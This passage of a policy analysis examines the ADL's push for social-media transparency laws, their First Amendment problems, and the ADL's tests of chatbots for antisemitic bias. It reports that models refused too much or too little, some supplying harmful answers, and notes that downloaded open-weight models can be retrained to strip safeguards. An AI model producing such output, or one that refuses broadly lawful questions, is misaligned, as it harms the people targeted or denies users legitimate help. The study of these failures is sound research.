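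The dismissal bars X from amending its complaint, but an appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which does not have to follow either judge. That court has considered a different New York law, which requires platforms to have a policy on "hateful conduct". X told Cronan that in that case the Second Circuit had endorsed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law* (2025). The Second Circuit had also asked New York's highest court whether platforms must adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. The state court heard argument in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY High Court, Volokh Tussle With Hate Speech Law's Requirements* (2026). The Stop Hiding Hate Act leaves definitions to the companies, which should make it easier to defend.

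### The federal STOP HATE Act

In July 2025 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Don Bacon, a Republican, reintroduced the STOP HATE Act at an event with Greenblatt. The bill is mainly about terrorism. It would require social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the US attorney general on how they enforce those terms, including against groups that the government designates as terrorist. Fines could reach $5 million a day. The bill went to committee in the House and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

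Using an official list of terrorist groups avoids some of the trouble with the term "extremism". X would not have to decide whether Hamas is a terrorist organisation, because the State Department already has. But X would still have to decide whether a student's post praising Hamas breaks its rules, and such praise is legal if the student acts independently of the group. The free-speech objection is that X might delete the post to avoid a dispute with the attorney general over its report. The fines are for reporting failures, not for leaving posts up, but they are more than 300 times California's maximum.

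### Fact or opinion?

Cronan and Smith disagree about whether a company's definition of hate speech is a fact about its product or an opinion. Cronan has the better argument when a company has already published a rule. If X's terms forbid attacking people for their religion, copying that rule into a report does not make X take a new position.

The calorie comparison fails once a company has to sort its rules under the state's headings. A calorie is the same at Burger King and Sweetgreen, but platforms do not agree on what extremism is. A network might ban "violent organisations" but have no rule that mentions "extremism". To answer New York, it must decide whether its rule belongs under that heading, and a wrong answer could lead to a penalty. The law then compels the company to express an opinion, if only a small one, on the kind of subject where companies disagree with officials.

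A law could avoid most of this by naming no subjects and requiring each company to publish all its rules and the number of posts it removed under each one. Facebook would then have to report on its hate speech rule without any state asking about hate. Smith distinguished AB 587 from the Texas and Florida disclosure rules partly because those rules did not single out controversial topics, so this design would have a better chance in the Ninth Circuit. The ADL would find it somewhat harder to compare platforms and would learn little about a platform that has no rule against hate, though users could at least see that the rule was missing.

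### Does disclosure change moderation?

There is little evidence that these laws reduce hate. The California committee's analysis cites a study of 500 million tweets from 100 cities, which found more hate crimes in cities with more discriminatory tweets. That finding is a reason to worry about hate, but it isn't evidence that making Twitter file reports would reduce it. California's experience adds little, because the state's first reports were due in January 2024 and the Ninth Circuit ruled against the category requirements that September.

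Reports could plausibly lead platforms to moderate better. Facebook tightened several rules during the 2020 advertising boycott, so bad publicity can sometimes change a large company's behaviour, and regular figures would give campaigners more to publicise. But reports could also make moderation worse. A platform that wants a low hate speech total could narrow its definition or flag fewer posts, which would improve its report while exposing users to more abuse.

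The ADL can also find some enforcement gaps without a law. It measured the fall in Twitter's response to hateful posts by reporting tweets and counting how many the company acted on. This kind of test compels nobody to speak and does not depend on how the company classifies posts. But only the platforms can supply figures on how many people saw a post before it was removed, or how often users won their appeals.

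## What the ADL asks of AI companies and lawmakers

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the ADL asked for similar rules on AI. In June 2023 it submitted comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president and was collecting views on how to hold AI developers accountable. *Submission for NTIA's AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) urged the federal government to require developers to undergo regular independent audits and publish reports much like those under AB 587.

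The ADL was more tentative about other rules. It said the government "may consider requiring" risk assessments and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful output. It also raised the idea of holding companies strictly liable for extremely hazardous uses of AI, meaning they would have to pay for any harm they caused, even if they had been careful.

The ADL wanted groups like itself on the red teams. OpenAI had hired academics, lawyers and security researchers to test GPT-4, but apparently nobody from the communities targeted by hate. The ADL also noticed that only one of the harmful requests listed in OpenAI's safety report was still unresolved at launch, a request for an antisemitic post.

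In August 2023 the ADL and the Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organisations, wrote to the president's science advisers (Leadership Conference and ADL, 2023). They wrote mainly about disinformation, but also asked legislators to check whether laws on doxing, cyberstalking and intimate images covered AI-generated material. They warned that platforms' automated moderation tools had wrongly flagged posts by activists and minority groups, a risk that would grow if platforms relied on AI to remove more hate.

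That November the head of CTS, Yael Eisenstat, told a Senate forum on AI and elections in a written statement that voluntary safeguards "are not sufficient in and of themselves" (Eisenstat, 2023, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). In 2018 she had worked on election advertising at Facebook, where her team proposed using AI to catch political ads with false information about voting. She says senior managers refused partly because the plan did not "scale globally". This is one former employee's account, but it shows why she doubted that companies would act unless the law required them to.

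The ADL made its later demands alongside its own tests of AI models. The table separates the steps the ADL asked companies to take voluntarily from those it wanted governments to require.

| Date | Voluntary steps | Binding rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Include civil society groups in red teaming, label AI-generated content and make harmful output easy to report. | Public reports and independent audits. Possibly also red teaming, risk assessments and strict liability. |
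| March 2025 | Test models with outside experts before release, examine training data for bias and follow the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). | Trust and safety practices, including third-party audits. Disclaimers on controversial topics, particularly the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. |
| December 2025 | Explain how each model handles hateful requests, and enforce rules against misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. | Third-party and government audits for bias, hate and harassment. Disclaimers on all AI output. Vetting of open-weight models before the government uses them. |
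| January 2026 | None specified. | "Meaningful safety measures", which the ADL did not define. |

The ADL made the January 2026 request in an email asking supporters to lobby Congress, but it did not name a bill for members to vote for.

### What the tests found

The ADL published four sets of results between March 2025 and July 2026. Newer models have since replaced most of those it tested.

| Published | Models | Size | Main results |
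| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3-8B | 34,400 responses | Llama showed the most bias overall. GPT and Claude did worst on Israel. |
| December 2025 | 17 open-weight models, tested in September 2025, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 for comparison | 1,700 responses from the open-weight models | Out of 100: GPT-4o 94, Phi-4 84, GPT-5 75, Gemma-3 57. |
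| January 2026 | Six leading models, tested from August to October 2025 | More than 25,000 chats | Out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31, Grok 21. |
| July 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, tested in March 2026 | 800 responses | Every model was worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. |

In its first test, the ADL's *Generating Hate* asked each model to rate its agreement with 86 statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). For most statements, a higher score meant less bias.

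The ADL's best evidence comes from two equally false statements about the September 11 attacks, which can be compared without taking a view on Israel. According to Jewish News' *Leading AI tools show antisemitic and anti-Israel bias, ADL finds*, all four models scored a perfect 4 when the statement blamed the US government. When it blamed "the Jews", Claude, Gemini and Llama averaged between 2.65 and 2.71, closer to "somewhat disagree" than to a firm rejection.

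Some of that gap may come from the test itself. The ADL asked models for the "most likely answer" to each question, which a model could take as a request to predict what people would say. The ADL also left refusals out of the averages, so a model that refused to discuss an antisemitic claim 90 times and answered badly 10 times would be scored only on the 10 bad answers. Llama refused 26 percent of the time and Gemini 1 percent, so their averages are hard to compare.

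Work by others suggests the problem isn't just a product of the ADL's methods. Jeffay (2026) reported in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* that Israeli researchers had found popular chatbots more likely to associate Jews with privilege and dominance, and less likely to associate them with warmth.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

Meta and Google both objected to the first test. A Meta spokesperson said in Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate ‘concerning’ bias against Israel and Jews* (2025) that people usually ask open-ended questions, not ones with "pre-selected multiple-choice answers". Meta also objected that the ADL had used an old model. Fox Business' *ADL issues 'urgent call' alleging anti-Israel bias* reports that Meta ran the same questions on a newer version and got different answers depending on the format. Google said the ADL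 had tested a developer version of Gemini, not the one consumers use.

Meta's objection about the model was reasonable, because the ADL compared Llama 3-8B, the smaller of the two versions Meta released in April 2024, with much larger systems. Llama's size is at least as likely to explain its poor results as its being an open model, which the ADL suggested as a possible cause.

Google's objection is weaker, because other companies build products on developer models. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn rejected a similar defence after Google's Gemma model generated a false claim that she had been accused of rape. She told the company that the distinction between consumer products and developer models "is not a justification".

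The ADL's January 2026 index addressed the question of format by also covering open-ended questions, longer conversations, document summaries and images. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that models did best on survey questions and worst when summarising documents. When asked to summarise hateful material, some produced arguments for it with no warning or rebuttal. The survey format that Meta criticised may therefore have made the models look better than they were.

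Daniel Kelley, who leads CTS, responded to the complaint about old models when he discussed the December study in Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts*. He said the ADL had prioritized the newest models available and had mostly used older ones to see how a model family changed over time. He also argued that old open-weight models still matter because people can still download them. That is a good reason to test them, but it doesn't make their scores a measure of what companies are releasing now.

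### When is criticism of Israel bias?

A harder dispute is over what the ADL counts as a bad answer. The January index has a category for "anti-Zionist" bias, which the ADL defines as antisemitism that targets Zionists or Zionism. Some of the material in this category is plainly conspiratorial. Kelley told JNS (*‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*) that researchers showed models a magazine cover blaming Zionists for the September 11 attacks, and that many produced talking points supporting the claim.

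But not everyone who opposes a Jewish state believes in conspiracies. The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which about 200 scholars signed in 2021, says that opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is not antisemitic in itself. Greenblatt said in 2022 that "anti-Zionism is antisemitism". Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether Israel should become a single state with equal rights for Jews and Palestinians, and the chatbot gives the arguments on both sides. A signatory of the declaration could call that answer fair, while someone who shares Greenblatt's view could fault it for treating an antisemitic position as respectable.

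The March 2025 test left even less room for such disagreement. It had separate categories for bias against Israel and for the war in Gaza, but a model could only agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat. The ADL admitted that this scale risked conflating false statements with prejudiced ones. Sceptics have another reason to question who chose the right answers, because the ADL produced the study with Builders for Tomorrow, a group that campaigns against "anti-Jewish and anti-West ideologies".

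Claude's results show how much the method can matter. In March 2025 the ADL singled out Claude and GPT for particularly high anti-Israel bias and treated Claude's refusals to answer some questions about Israel as possible bias. Ten months later it called Claude's ability to counter anti-Zionist theories exceptional. Anthropic had released newer models by then, but the scoring had also changed. According to JNS, the index gave models more credit when they refused an antisemitic request and explained why.

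The same disagreement over definitions affects the Persian study, *Lost in Translation*, which the ADL (2026) released on 8 July after testing models during that year's war between the United States and Iran. *Lost in Translation* cites Gemini's Persian answer about whether Iran spreads antisemitism as an example of soft language. Gemini answered that it depends on the definition, and that Iran's conduct qualifies under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which includes denying Jews' right to self-determination. An English answer that named Iran's antisemitism directly was clearer, but the Persian one described a real disagreement.

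Other findings in the study don't depend on definitions. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian. Some Persian answers discussed an American war with Iran as a future possibility after it had begun. The ADL concedes that it applied a "Western framework", and it had native Persian speakers review its questions and findings. It reports 800 responses, but eight questions put ten times to four models in two languages should produce 640.

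In The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*, Greenblatt said that the models "fueled conspiracy theories about Jews". Most of the published examples are milder. In one, Grok denied in Persian that President Trump was a puppet of the Jews but said Israel's prime minister had great influence over him. The ADL faults the answer for implying some truth in the conspiracy theory, although an allied leader's influence is also an ordinary subject of political debate.

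### Are open-weight models less safe?

The ADL bases its demand that governments audit open-weight models on its December 2025 study, *The Safety Divide*. Researchers asked each model ten questions, ten times each, and scored how often it refused, evaded its safety rules or produced harmful content. Models gave harmful answers 68 percent of the time to a question about illicit firearms and 14 percent of the time to one seeking Holocaust denial. They gave harmful answers 44 percent of the time to a question about the locations of synagogues and nearby gun shops, although many of the addresses were wrong.

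Some closed models scored lower than open ones. OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model, scored 75, while the open-weight Phi-4 scored 84 and GPT-4o, an older closed model from OpenAI, scored 94. The ADL argues that GPT-5's answers may not have been worse. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to give partial or high-level answers where GPT-4o would refuse, and GPT-5 often criticised an antisemitic trope within an answer instead of opening with a warning.

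That explanation is reasonable, but it undermines the scoring system. The ADL looked for harmful content partly by searching for words such as "racist", "weapon" and "discriminate". A response that calls a claim racist and explains why it is false could therefore lose points, while a simple refusal would not. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 99 by refusing almost everything, so the ADL left it out of most of its results. People also reviewed some responses, but the ADL acknowledges that mistakes may remain and calls the study exploratory.

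If GPT-5 deserves this benefit of the doubt, some of the low-scoring open-weight models may deserve it too. Other ADL research also suggests that refusing is not always best. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes an ADL-supported study in which a specially trained chatbot durably reduced such beliefs by discussing them with participants.

The better argument for treating open-weight models differently is that developers lose control of them. If ChatGPT starts producing Holocaust denial, OpenAI can change it for everyone, but Google cannot change a copy of Gemma that someone has already downloaded, and that person can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Blackburn made a similar complaint when she told Google that others were repackaging and redistributing the model that had defamed her. The ADL's scores do not measure this risk because it tested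 models by asking them questions, without retraining them.

### Does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

Section 230 probably does not protect an AI company when its chatbot composes the text itself. The law covers only information that somebody else provided, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating that information. In the example of the baker, the man who lied about her on Facebook was the provider. If a customer instead asks Gemini about the bakery and Gemini invents the poisoning accusation, no user wrote it, and the baker would have a good argument that Google at least partly created it.

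Other cases are less clear. Gemini might copy the accusation word for word from a website, which looks more like a search result. Or the man might ask Gemini to turn his lie into a convincing review, in which case Google's software would be wording a false claim that he supplied.

In its 2023 comment, the ADL noted that lawmakers had said Section 230 would not protect systems like ChatGPT, and that similar views had come up at the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*. At that hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content, so the law does not protect it. Neither the lawmakers' statements nor remarks made at a hearing bind a court. The ADL said only that there must be "some legal accountability for unlawful harms", which is consistent with its position on social media.

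Losing Section 230's protection would not make a company liable for every bad answer. The ADL mentioned the first defamation suit against OpenAI, which the radio host Mark Walters had just filed after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had embezzled money. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The ADL wants governments to require disclaimers, but these could help companies defeat lawsuits from people their chatbots have harmed.

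Most antisemitic output is also lawful, just as most hateful posts are, so there is usually no claim for Section 230 to block.

### Can a government require better answers?

The strength of the First Amendment objection to the ADL's demands depends on what a law requires. The government can refuse to buy a model that fails its tests, as any customer can, so the proposal to vet open-weight models before government use withstands the objection. A law requiring companies to test models and publish the results would be harder to defend, but it would still let them decide what their chatbots say.

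A law that penalised companies for a low score on antisemitism would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Courts have not settled how far a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech, but developers choose how their models handle political subjects, and users have their own right to receive lawful information. An official who could fine OpenAI because ChatGPT was too critical of Israel could also fine the company because ChatGPT was too sympathetic. The ADL might like the first auditor's standards but object to those set under the next administration.

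The proposed disclaimers raise a similar problem. A notice that AI can make mistakes is factual and uncontroversial, but a special warning on answers about Israel and the Palestinians would make a company single out a political dispute, much as AB 587 did. In its 2023 comment, the ADL answers objections about privacy, trade secrets and innovation but does not discuss the First Amendment. It does not discuss the issue in the December 2025 report either, although by then it had seen AB 587 fail on that ground.

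### State laws and catastrophic risk

Another unresolved question is whether a federal AI law should displace state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Leadership Conference, which lists the ADL among its board organisations, opposed the moratorium, but that listing does not show that the ADL signed the coalition's letters on the subject.

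The ADL took no position on federal preemption of state laws in its main AI statements from 2023 to 2026. In its comment to the NTIA, it said the federal government should "lead", which could mean setting a minimum standard that states may exceed. Its joint letter with the Leadership Conference discussed updating both state and federal laws. The ADL has a practical reason to oppose broad preemption, because its successes on doxing, swatting and platform reporting have all come from state legislatures.

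The ADL's proposals overlap considerably with those of people who worry that AI could cause mass casualties or escape human control. Both groups want developers to test models before release, let outsiders check the results and tell the public about the risks. Many in both groups also think open-weight models need special attention, and in its 2023 comment the ADL cited the regulation of nuclear materials as a precedent.

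They differ about which harms should come first. In 2023 the ADL complained that AI companies were overlooking present harms, such as online hate, while others described the technology as an existential threat. Kelley made a milder version of this argument to JNS in 2026, agreeing that chatbots must not help people build bombs or chemical weapons. But he thought companies' focus on such "catastrophic harms" helped explain why their models were poor at recognising extremist ideas.

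A law written to manage catastrophic risks may do little about antisemitism. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A developer could comply without testing whether its chatbot repeats antisemitic conspiracy theories. Legislators could require such tests in the same reports, but they would then have to decide what counts as antisemitism, a question that doesn't arise in rules on chemical weapons.
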